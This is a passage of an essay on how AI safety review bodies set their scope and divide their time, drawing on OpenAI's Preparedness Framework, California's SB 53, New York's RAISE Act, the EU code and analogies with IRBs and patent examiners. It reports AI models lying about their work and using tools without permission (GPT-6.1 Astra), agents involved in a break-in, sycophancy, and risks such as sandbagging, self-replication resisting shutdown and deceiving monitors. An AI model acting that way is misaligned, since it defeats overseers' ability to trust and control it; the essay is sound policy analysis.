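One of the new duties fits the Safety Advisory Group's purpose less well. If employees disagree about whether to publish an incident, the group now decides. Publication can help other companies avoid the same mistake, but it is partly a matter of public relations, and the group's members are there to judge dangerous capabilities. IRBs took on privacy reviews in much the same way, because a committee already existed. The extra work will be trivial if such disagreements are rare.

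### Legal duties on top of voluntary ones

In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* presented the company's safety framework as part of the promises it had made at international AI summits. Within a year, European and Californian law had turned several such promises into legal duties.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four named dangers:

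- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation.

They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole". The four named dangers are fairly specific, but "society as a whole" is so broad that it could eventually cover almost anything.

A law can widen the scope of safety review well before anyone does the additional review. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. They must also explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. That duty had been in force for six months when the break-in at Hugging Face happened, yet OpenAI wasn't monitoring the tests that went wrong.

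OpenAI (2026) kept its Preparedness Framework when it published the Frontier Governance Framework for these laws. OpenAI notes that only the newer framework depends on legal thresholds for the computing power used to train a model. The two also define catastrophic risk differently, so a reviewer might have to judge the same model by two standards.

This change is the most likely of those at AI companies to repeat the IRBs' experience with inspectors, because companies may put their effort into the documents that a government can easily check. The risk will grow if every state writes its own version. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says that New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks.

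The same report makes a good case for SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong policy, while late ones may leave people unprotected. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. California deliberately made the risks more visible so that officials could learn how severe and how likely they are. This is sensible while companies hold most of the information, provided that officials read the disclosures.

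### Review that protects a company's reputation

In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a "sensitive topics" check to its review of research papers that year. Researchers had to consult the company's legal, policy and public relations staff before working on certain subjects, such as analyzing faces or classifying people by race, gender or politics. The subjects also included the oil industry, China, and content recommendation systems, which are an important part of Google's business. Google explained on an internal page that seemingly harmless projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

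Some changes that reviewers requested seem to have had little to do with safety. A senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems. According to Reuters, a draft had mentioned concerns that such systems could spread disinformation and increase political polarization. The published version said instead that they could promote accurate information and diverse content.

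The report came three weeks after Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google's managers had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru said Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said the paper fell below the company's standard because it ignored relevant research. That is a normal objection in a quality review, but outside experts had no part in the decision, and Google had an obvious interest in the result.

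Google had legitimate reasons to check some of this work. Research on identifying people's ethnicity from their faces can do harm, and a company may correct false statements about its own products. But publishing a paper that criticizes recommendation systems mainly exposes their faults and doesn't make the systems more dangerous. The reviewers seem to have wanted to prevent that exposure. University boards made a similar mistake when they rejected research on discrimination because of its possible political impact.

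Google later narrowed the process. In February 2021, Reuters reported that the company was testing a questionnaire to sort projects by risk and expected most papers to need no extra vetting.

Other companies have since faced similar allegations. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publication, and an employee said the company had blocked a paper that would have compared Google's Gemini model unfavorably with a rival. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. In September 2025 current and former Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had interfered with research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 related studies since 2022.

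These accounts come mostly from unhappy employees, but they do show that AI companies have used review to protect their image. The reviewers were checking research papers, not deciding whether a model was safe to release, so the accounts don't show that a public relations department has taken control of a safety committee. Still, a company could easily extend the practice to a safety committee whose rules mention "reputational harm".

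### Scope that shrank

The scope of a review body can also shrink. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A year earlier, as Fearnley and Habli note, the government had described biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy as relevant to safety.

There was no evidence that AI had become less biased in the meantime, so neither the severity nor the probability of harm from bias explains the change. The government had new priorities, and the new name suited them. The narrower remit doesn't show that anyone compared the risks before choosing it, though it may still have been wise, since a small institute can't study everything and other British regulators already deal with discrimination.

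The change was also smaller than it looked. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work would not change. It kept studying political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on AI, both far from national security in the ordinary sense. On the day of the announcement it also gained a team on criminal misuse, whose subjects include fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse. These are grave crimes that the police need help with, but they are different from the catastrophes the government set up the institute to address.

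The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told the center to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also told the center to guard American companies against "burdensome" regulation by foreign governments, which is trade policy rather than safety.

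## What minor cases take from the review of catastrophic risks

A safety body that takes on new subjects doesn't necessarily get worse at its old ones. The claim that it does rests on four premises, and each of them can fail:

1. The experts on a review body have a limited number of hours. This is false if the company adds reviewers or postpones decisions whenever the caseload grows.
2. Each added case uses some of those hours. This is false if an assistant or a piece of software can deal with it.
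3. The hours come out of the time for grave cases. This is false if the body sets that time aside beforehand.
4. The chance of finding a serious flaw depends on how long reviewers look. This is false if the flaw is obvious, or if the reviewers lack the knowledge to recognize it however long they look.

If all four premises hold, every minor case lowers the chance of catching a grave flaw. The first two probably held for ethics boards in 1998, when the Inspector General found that some boards had less than two minutes per item. At a leading AI company, the minor cases would mostly be extra questions about one model, such as whether it flatters its users.

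### A worked illustration

Suppose a committee has 100 hours a month. If a case contains a serious flaw, the committee finds it after t hours with probability

1 − e^(−t/10)

The first hours of review are the most productive. Ten hours give a 63 percent chance of finding the flaw, and ten more raise it only to 86 percent. The example below uses invented numbers, with five grave cases in every month.

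| Minor cases | How the committee divides its time | Hours per grave case | Grave flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Equally | 10 | 63% |
| 45 | Equally | 2 | 18% |
| 45 | Half an hour per minor case | 15.5 | 79% |
| 5 | Half an hour per minor case | 19.5 | 86% |

If a committee divides its time equally among all its cases, adding forty minor ones cuts the share of grave flaws it finds from 63 to 18 percent. If a committee instead spends half an hour on each minor case, the same addition cuts the share only from 86 to 79 percent. The second committee could take on about 100 minor cases before its detection rate fell to the 63 percent that the first achieved with ten cases.

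Treating all cases equally therefore causes much more of the harm than the number of cases does. Seven percentage points could still matter a great deal. If one grave case in ten had a serious flaw, the committee would miss about one more serious flaw every two and a half years, and one might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The half-hour limit also works only if the committee sorts its cases correctly.

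The argument is strongest for flaws that a good reviewer can find, but not quickly. If the flaws were ten times easier to find, two hours would still catch 86 percent of them. If they were a hundred times harder, even ten hours would catch only 1 percent, and dropping the minor cases would hardly help.

### Reviewers' time and their errors

The best evidence that time matters comes from the US Patent Office. Its examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. The office allows them 10 to 15 percent less time per application with each promotion to a higher pay grade. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a field, so senior examiners don't get easier ones.

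Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed examiners through these promotions across more than a million applications. When an examiner's time fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and less often objected that an invention was obvious, which is the objection that takes the most work. The extra patents seem to have been worse, because the European and Japanese offices, which spend more on each application, were less likely to grant patents for the same inventions.

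Time mattered only for some kinds of application. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) found an effect for drug patents on secondary features, such as how a patient takes the drug, but none for patents on a drug's active ingredient, where an examiner can search for a defined chemical structure. After a single promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. It fell less if the examiner could probably consult a European search report. When the Patent Office gave every examiner two more hours per application in 2010, the quality of secondary patents improved.

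Review of catastrophic AI risks is more like review of the secondary patents, because nobody can look up a complete list of the ways a model might defeat its safeguards. The default is similar too. A patent examiner who can't find a reason to refuse in the time available has to grant the patent. At OpenAI, leadership can go ahead without the Safety Advisory Group, so a release doesn't automatically stop if the group runs out of time. An ethics board has the opposite default. A study can't start until the board approves it, so overload causes delay as well as mistakes.

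Radiologists also miss more when they work faster. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of overlooking something by 25 percent. This effect is smaller than in the illustration, where cutting the time per case from ten hours to five raises the number of missed flaws by 65 percent. The article also cites research in which errors rose when radiologists read more than 20 CT scans of the torso a day. In a small survey in the south of France, 80 percent of radiologists read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift.

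Minor cases could do harm even if they took no time from serious ones, because people are worse at finding things they rarely see. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A committee that mostly sees harmless cases may likewise stop expecting a dangerous one.

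Hospitals have a related problem called alarm fatigue, in which staff hear so many false alarms that they begin to ignore real ones. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in 2013 that between 85 and 99 percent of alarms needed no action from staff. It had received reports of 80 deaths connected with alarms over three and a half years.

AI companies could create the same problem with vague definitions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that without a clear definition of "loss of control", people may raise alarms about much less serious events and make the real danger seem speculative. They quote a Senate bill whose definition includes an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that definition could cover a chatbot that writes a paragraph when its user asked for a table. Their warning is sensible, but they did not measure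 whether false alarms have this effect on AI reviewers.

OpenAI now has many more alerts to deal with. It monitors most internal and external use of its models, including all internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Before OpenAI expanded its monitoring, staff let the hacking tests continue after an alert in June. Alarm fatigue could explain this, but so could misjudgment.

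### Time and staff at AI companies

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some of its latest models. Testers had spent months on earlier models, including six on GPT-4, according to one of them. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Automation may speed up routine checks, but it probably helps less with open-ended searches for new dangers.

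In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open model, which anyone can download and run, to do more safety tests and review high-risk areas. According to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), Sam Altman stressed that OpenAI could not take the model back once it was public. OpenAI released it the following month.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after the announcement. By then it had confirmed that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them,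 without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company significantly strengthened its protections before the release, and the internal tests that prompted the warning took place before the 27 days began. Still, four weeks is a short time to design new safeguards for such a model and look for ways around them.

Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that September and planned another for October. At that pace, reviewers have little time to recover between releases.

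But the limit on reviewers' time is partly a company's choice. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources toward safety during its pause in training, though it took a serious incident, the Hugging Face break-in, to prompt the change.

All of this is evidence that reviewers at AI companies are short of time, but only records of how a committee spends its time could show whether minor cases are the reason.

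### What minor cases contribute

Reviewing minor cases can make reviewers better at spotting serious ones. *Radiologist burnout* notes that AI could take over normal mammograms, but that reading many of them helps radiologists remember what healthy anatomy looks like and gives them experience they need to teach trainees. Someone who had only reviewed dangerous models might similarly struggle to recognize what was unusual about them. But routine work can dull attention, and *Error and discrepancy in radiology* lists constant repetition of similar tasks among the possible causes of error. A new reviewer probably learns much more from the first twenty harmless cases than from the next two hundred.

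Minor cases can also be early signs of grave ones. The events that led to the Hugging Face break-in began with an agent stuck on a spreadsheet task, which nobody would have called a catastrophic risk at the time. A committee that reviewed only catastrophic risks would not have looked at it. However, OpenAI staff saw some of the early signs and still let the agents continue. Somebody has to check small incidents for signs of larger dangers, but that doesn't require a senior committee to debate each one.

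A larger caseload may also help a safety team get more staff. If the company in the illustration added ten hours for every new case, the committee could review all 50 cases and still find 63 percent of grave flaws. It would find far more of them if it spent most of the extra time on the grave cases. A body that handles only rare disasters may look idle in a quiet year and lose its budget, so some routine work could help protect its funding.

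Reviewers' hours are not interchangeable. A company can hire people to check whether a chatbot is rude much more easily than it can hire people who understand both virology and language models. If the minor cases need the same few specialists, hiring generalists won't replace the time those specialists lose. Adding staff relieves overload only if the new staff can take over the minor cases or are qualified to review the grave ones.

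### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public

Many critics of AI safety make the opposite complaint, that worry about future catastrophes takes attention from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated different risks of AI.

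Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference was not quite statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. It disappeared in the third and largest experiment. Whatever they had read, participants generally thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

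This is good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, though reading five headlines once is a weak test of what years of news coverage might do. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the result to support the broader claim that one worry about AI usually adds to another instead of replacing it.

The result can't settle the question about review bodies. People can become more worried about bias and extinction at the same time, but a biosecurity expert's time is limited, and hours spent reviewing a chatbot's politeness leave fewer for biological weapons. The distraction hypothesis is also about the reverse effect, whether grave risks draw attention away from smaller ones. To test committees, researchers could plant hazards in their cases, as GAO did with its surgical gel, and vary the number of minor cases.

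### Commercial pressure as a rival explanation

Overload can weaken the review of grave risks because overloaded reviewers miss flaws. Commercial pressure can also weaken it, because a company may give its reviewers too little time to find a flaw, or may release the model even though they found one.

Pressure can produce the same result as overload. If the company in the illustration cut its committee from 100 hours a month to 20, the committee would have two hours for each of its original ten cases and find 18 percent of grave flaws, just as it did with forty extra cases. Refusing all the minor cases would raise that only to 33 percent. If executives acted on only half of the flaws reviewers reported, even the committee that found 79 percent would stop only 39 percent. A narrower scope would help in both situations, but much less than more time or a binding veto.

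The Patent Office has both problems. Wasserman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the office's examination fees cover less than half the cost of examination, and that it relies on other fees it collects only if it grants a patent. This gives it a financial reason to approve more patents when money is short. The fees can't easily explain why the same examiner approves more patents after a promotion, so time seems to matter too. Frakes and Wasserman therefore proposed changing the fees and giving examiners more time, as well as limiting repeat applications.

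AI companies have strong commercial reasons to hurry. OpenAI announced its August pause a few days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Both companies were preparing for expected stock-market listings, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later argued for rules that would apply to every leading company, because one that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. That argument is probably true, though it also suits OpenAI, which would like its rivals to slow down too.

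At least one company has clearly released a model despite its reviewers' doubts. In spring 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that an update to GPT-4o behaved slightly oddly. Users in trials liked it, so the company released it, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people excessively. OpenAI later admitted that releasing it was the wrong decision. The danger was far from catastrophic, but the company had failed to act on a warning, and more time for review would not necessarily have helped.

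For AI companies, commercial pressure is the better-supported explanation. Companies have reportedly shortened tests, and one has admitted overriding its testers' doubts, while the evidence for overload by minor cases comes almost entirely from other fields. Commercial pressure can also contribute to overload, because a company in a hurry is less likely to hire enough reviewers for the cases it gives them.

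### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Safety concerns sometimes outweigh commercial pressure. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) described this as a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

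OpenAI's latest model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The second fault may be connected to the improvement. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence against its unauthorized behavior.

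This decision is evidence against the view that AI companies always ignore their reviewers, but weaker evidence that they would listen when more money was at stake. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so its customers already had a very capable model. After the Hugging Face break-in, another accident would also have been unusually damaging to the company's reputation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day.

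The published accounts also credit researchers and internal tests, but describe no role for the Safety Advisory Group. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had made it. He also wanted independent oversight, so that such choices don't depend on a voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Both comments appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

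The GPT-6.1 Astra case is a problem for the view that safety committees should consider only catastrophes. Failing to mention a skipped step or opening an app without asking is minor in itself, but the same habits could help cause a disaster in a model that can work for hours unsupervised and break into well-protected systems. If OpenAI's reviewers had counted only the harm in each test, and not what the behavior could lead to, they would have missed the reason to stop Astra.

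## Rules for what a review body must and must not consider

A scope rule states in writing which cases and harms a review body may consider. A rule limited to actual disasters would have excluded GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, while a rule covering anything a user might dislike would have admitted those faults along with every complaint about the chatbot's tone.

Existing rules use three methods, often together:

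- A severity floor shuts out harms below a certain size. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals only with "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- A list names the kinds of harm that count. California's SB 53 lists three, one of which is a model that escapes "the control of its frontier developer or user".
- A ban takes a kind of harm off the table, however serious it may be. The Common Rule tells IRBs that they "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

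Such rules settle some arguments in advance. Without them, a committee member who worries about a remote or minor harm has to persuade colleagues that it matters, and they have to spend time answering. But the people who write the rules must guess correctly which harms will be grave.

### OpenAI's severity floor

OpenAI's floor is so high that a cyberattack killing 500 people and costing $50 billion would fall below it. The floor is meant to keep attention on the worst risks, and OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

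Whether this is a good bargain depends on how much of the total harm comes from the largest events. Suppose that losses follow a power law, so that the chance of a loss greater than x is

(m/x)^α

where m is the smallest possible loss and α measures how quickly large losses become rare. If α is greater than 1, events above a floor F account for a share (m/F)^(α−1) of all the expected harm.

If the floor is 1,000 times the smallest loss and α is 1.1, only about one event in 2,000 is above the floor, but those events cause half of all the harm. A committee that ignored everything else would be using its time very well. If α is 2, only one event in a million is above the floor, and the same committee would be almost useless because such events cause only a thousandth of the harm.

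Deaths in wars and epidemics are closer to the example with the lower α, since a few events account for much of the total. There have been too few large AI disasters to estimate α for AI, so OpenAI's high floor is a bet, though a reasonable one for a committee whose job is to prevent catastrophes.

### The five criteria

A danger also has to pass five tests before it becomes what OpenAI calls a tracked category, which the company measures for every covered deployment and prepares safeguards against in advance. OpenAI based the tests partly on Meta's framework. The danger must be:

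1. Plausible. Someone can describe a chain of events by which the model's ability leads to severe harm.
2. Measurable. OpenAI has, or can build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe. The harm could reach the floor.
4. Net new. Nobody could already do the same thing, on the same scale and at the same cost, with the tools of about 2021 and without frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy can stop it.

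The fourth test sensibly compares each model with the tools available at a fixed date. If OpenAI used the latest tools instead, every model would look only slightly more dangerous than the last, and none would count as a new danger.

Three categories currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework's first version, from 2023, promised a continual search for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophic risk nobody had yet identified. The 2025 version still allows additions, but skeptics can object to them on five grounds.

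Dangers that fail a test can become research categories if they might still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI studies these but does not have to measure them for each deployment. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided;
- sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on safety tests;
- autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown;
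- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or models that monitor it;
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

The entry on undermining safeguards matters in cases like GPT-6.1 Astra. If a model is highly capable in any tracked category and OpenAI discovers that it tends to undermine its safeguards, the argument that those safeguards are adequate has to hold despite that tendency. A habit of hiding skipped steps, for instance, casts doubt on any safeguard that relies on the model's own account of what it did. The framework thus lets reviewers consider a small fault without lowering the threshold, provided they can connect it to a large danger.

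### Which models the framework covers

A new or updated deployment falls under the framework if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an earlier safeguards report already deals with the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release;
- an agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only employees will use it;
- a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior;
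- a minor update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

This leaves out a great deal. For example, an update can make a chatbot flatter its users, as one to GPT-4o did in 2025, without bringing any tracked ability closer to a threshold. Models that OpenAI adapts from a less dangerous one also ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to think they have become much more capable. According to Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the updated framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose, though he was otherwise glad of the update.

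OpenAI may soon replace the April 2025 version of its safety rules, most of which dates back to 2023, with a rewrite it began in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI still used the existing thresholds when it rated Astra as Critical that September, and it does not appear to have published a third version since.

### The decision to drop persuasion

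OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category in 2023 but removed it two years later, without making it a research category. The company argued that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labeling AI-made content. For the remaining risks, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the company's rules for how models should behave, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and its investigations of misuse, including covert influence campaigns.

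OpenAI did not publish a verdict on each of the five criteria, but persuasion seems to meet two of them. It is measurable, because researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after a conversation. It is also net new in OpenAI's sense, because although propaganda is old, nobody in 2021 could afford to argue patiently, knowledgeably and individually with every voter in a country.

The other three are harder. A propaganda campaign could conceivably start a riot or a war, but only through many steps, and people make their own choices at each one. People usually change their opinions gradually and can change them back, though they can't easily rerun an election.

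The main difficulty is severity, which OpenAI's framework measures by deaths and financial losses. A stolen election might not cause enough of either to qualify, yet many people would regard it as worse than an expensive cyberattack. OpenAI was probably right to say that ordinary political persuasion does not meet its definition, but the definition leaves out what most people fear about such persuasion.

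Critics had a good answer on extreme persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that society must deal with many aspects of the problem but denied that this excused OpenAI. He pointed to the Critical threshold in the 2023 version, a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could persuade a laboratory worker to release a virus or an engineer to switch off a safeguard. Harm of this kind would easily reach the floor, and labeling AI-made content would not prevent it. He also put the question to o3, one of OpenAI's own models. Its response described the company's argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. That recommendation was sensible, although a chatbot's opinion is poor evidence for it.

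Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, took a milder view, telling Fortune that OpenAI was moving persuasion to a different level of policy and not necessarily neglecting it. That may be right, but the company's other measures mostly set rules for users or catch misuse after it has begun. None of them includes a published level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold a model back.

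Large experiments soon showed that chatbots could change political opinions substantially. In December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* on conversations between 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive. The most effective methods also tended to make models less accurate. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* the same month that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about four points on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about ten points.

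These results strengthen the case that persuasion is measurable and net new. They provide much less evidence of severity, because participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot and a changed survey answer is far less serious than a riot. They also do not show that any model is close to convincing almost anyone of almost anything. The evidence therefore supports making persuasion a research category more clearly than tracking it for every release.

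The omission looks odd next to OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons. The company kept them in the framework as a research category, partly because it can't fully study them without access to classified information, yet it entirely dropped a danger that researchers were measuring with tens of thousands of volunteers.

OpenAI brought persuasion back in May 2026, when its Frontier Governance Framework included "harmful manipulation", as the European code requires. But OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks in the framework and none for manipulation, where it describes its approach as "exploratory". It argues that monitoring a model after release works better than testing it beforehand. The argument has some merit, because an influence campaign often shows up as a pattern across many accounts and not in any single answer. But a committee can't use monitoring after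 release to decide whether to release the model in the first place. A company can therefore be required to consider a harm while its reviewers have no way to decide how much of it is too much.

### Catastrophic risk in law

Governments have set their floors much lower than OpenAI's, and they combine them with lists. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

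- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's dollar threshold is at least 200 times as high as California's. California's statute also counts serious injuries, whereas the Frontier Governance Framework's example of the threshold includes only deaths.

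The law also excludes a risk if the model merely supplies information that people can get in much the same form elsewhere. The other source can't be another AI model of the same general kind, so a company can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives it too. OpenAI's use of 2021 as a baseline addresses the same problem.

An earlier version of the bill required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. These could result from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The final law halves the number of victims but requires the harm to come from a single incident. It therefore covers smaller disasters than the earlier version, but is less suited to harm that accumulates.

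New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, also set the floor at 100 people or $1 billion, the Kiowa County Press reported. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate now uses California's figures and single-incident wording.

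The EU's AI Act sets no such figure. It defines systemic risk by a model's significant effect on the European market, including harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread on a large scale. The code of practice adds four named dangers, but even their boundaries are unclear. Stix and colleagues compare the code's definition of loss of control with the one in the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments. Under the report's definition, control is lost only if there is no clear way to regain it. The code does not clearly require that, so it can cover an escape that engineers could reverse within hours.

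### One event under four rules

An invented case shows how much these differences matter. A criminal gang sets an AI agent to phone elderly people and trick them out of their savings. Over six months the agent takes an average of $2,000 from 600,000 people, or $1.2 billion in all. Nobody dies. The gang collects the money but leaves the calls entirely to the agent.

| Rule | Is the harm large enough? | Is it the right kind of harm? | Result |
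|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No. The floor is hundreds of billions of dollars | No. Neither fraud nor persuasion is a tracked category | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Only if all the thefts count as one incident | Yes. The list includes theft by false pretense without human oversight | Doubtful |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Probably, since its definition closely follows California's | Doubtful |
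| EU code of practice | No fixed figure, but the harm is widespread | Probably, as harmful manipulation | Probably covered |

The answer in California depends on what counts as a "single incident", which SB 53 doesn't define. A prosecutor could argue that one agent running one scheme is one incident, while a company's lawyers could argue that there were 600,000 incidents. The earlier draft's phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" would have settled the matter in the prosecutor's favor.

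Small changes to the story would also change the result, even though the victims would lose the same amount of money. If gang members supervised each call and used the model only to write their scripts, the theft would no longer be on California's list. If the agent instead stole the whole $1.2 billion in one night by hacking a payment company, the theft would clearly meet the definition.

The American definitions are still useful because a company can easily apply a number and a short list, and can tell in advance roughly what the state expects. The European definition is better at catching strange or gradual harms, but reviewers could spend months debating what counts as a significant effect on society. SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the companies that the law covers, but this requirement doesn't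 cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

### The ban on long-range effects

Since 1981, regulations have barred IRBs from counting the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the study's risks. The regulations give effects on public policy as an example. The Common Rule adopted this ban from the 1981 regulations, and the revision that took effect in 2018 kept it.

The ban protects researchers from censorship of unwelcome conclusions. If a study finds that a popular welfare program doesn't work, politicians may cut the program and poor families may suffer. A board that could count this harm as a risk of the research could block almost any study with an unwelcome conclusion. The ban also limits the board to considering what might happen to the people in the study, which it can judge.

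Reviewers don't always obey rules about what they may consider. In Stephen Ceci's experiment, published four years after the ban took effect, boards still rejected studies of hiring discrimination because of the findings' possible political impact, which is very nearly what the regulation forbids them to consider. The ban gave rejected researchers a strong argument, but nobody outside the board had to check that members had obeyed it.

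The rule is also lopsided. Boards must weigh the risks to subjects against the importance of the knowledge a study may produce, so they can consider the good that the findings may do in the world but not the harm.

Limiting review to the risks to participants rarely causes trouble in medicine, because the gravest dangers usually fall on the patients in the trial, but in AI research they often fall on other people. In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford reported that software could guess from dating-site photographs whether a person was gay, more accurately than human judges could. Stanford's IRB had approved the study. The study added little danger for the people in the photographs, but a government that punishes homosexuality could use the same method on anyone. The researchers said they wanted to warn the public about a threat that already existed. Perhaps they were right to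 publish, but weighing that argument wasn't the IRB's job, and no other committee had to do it.

Much AI research never reaches an IRB. A team that trains a more capable model on internet text may have no human subjects in the legal sense, even if the model later affects many people.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

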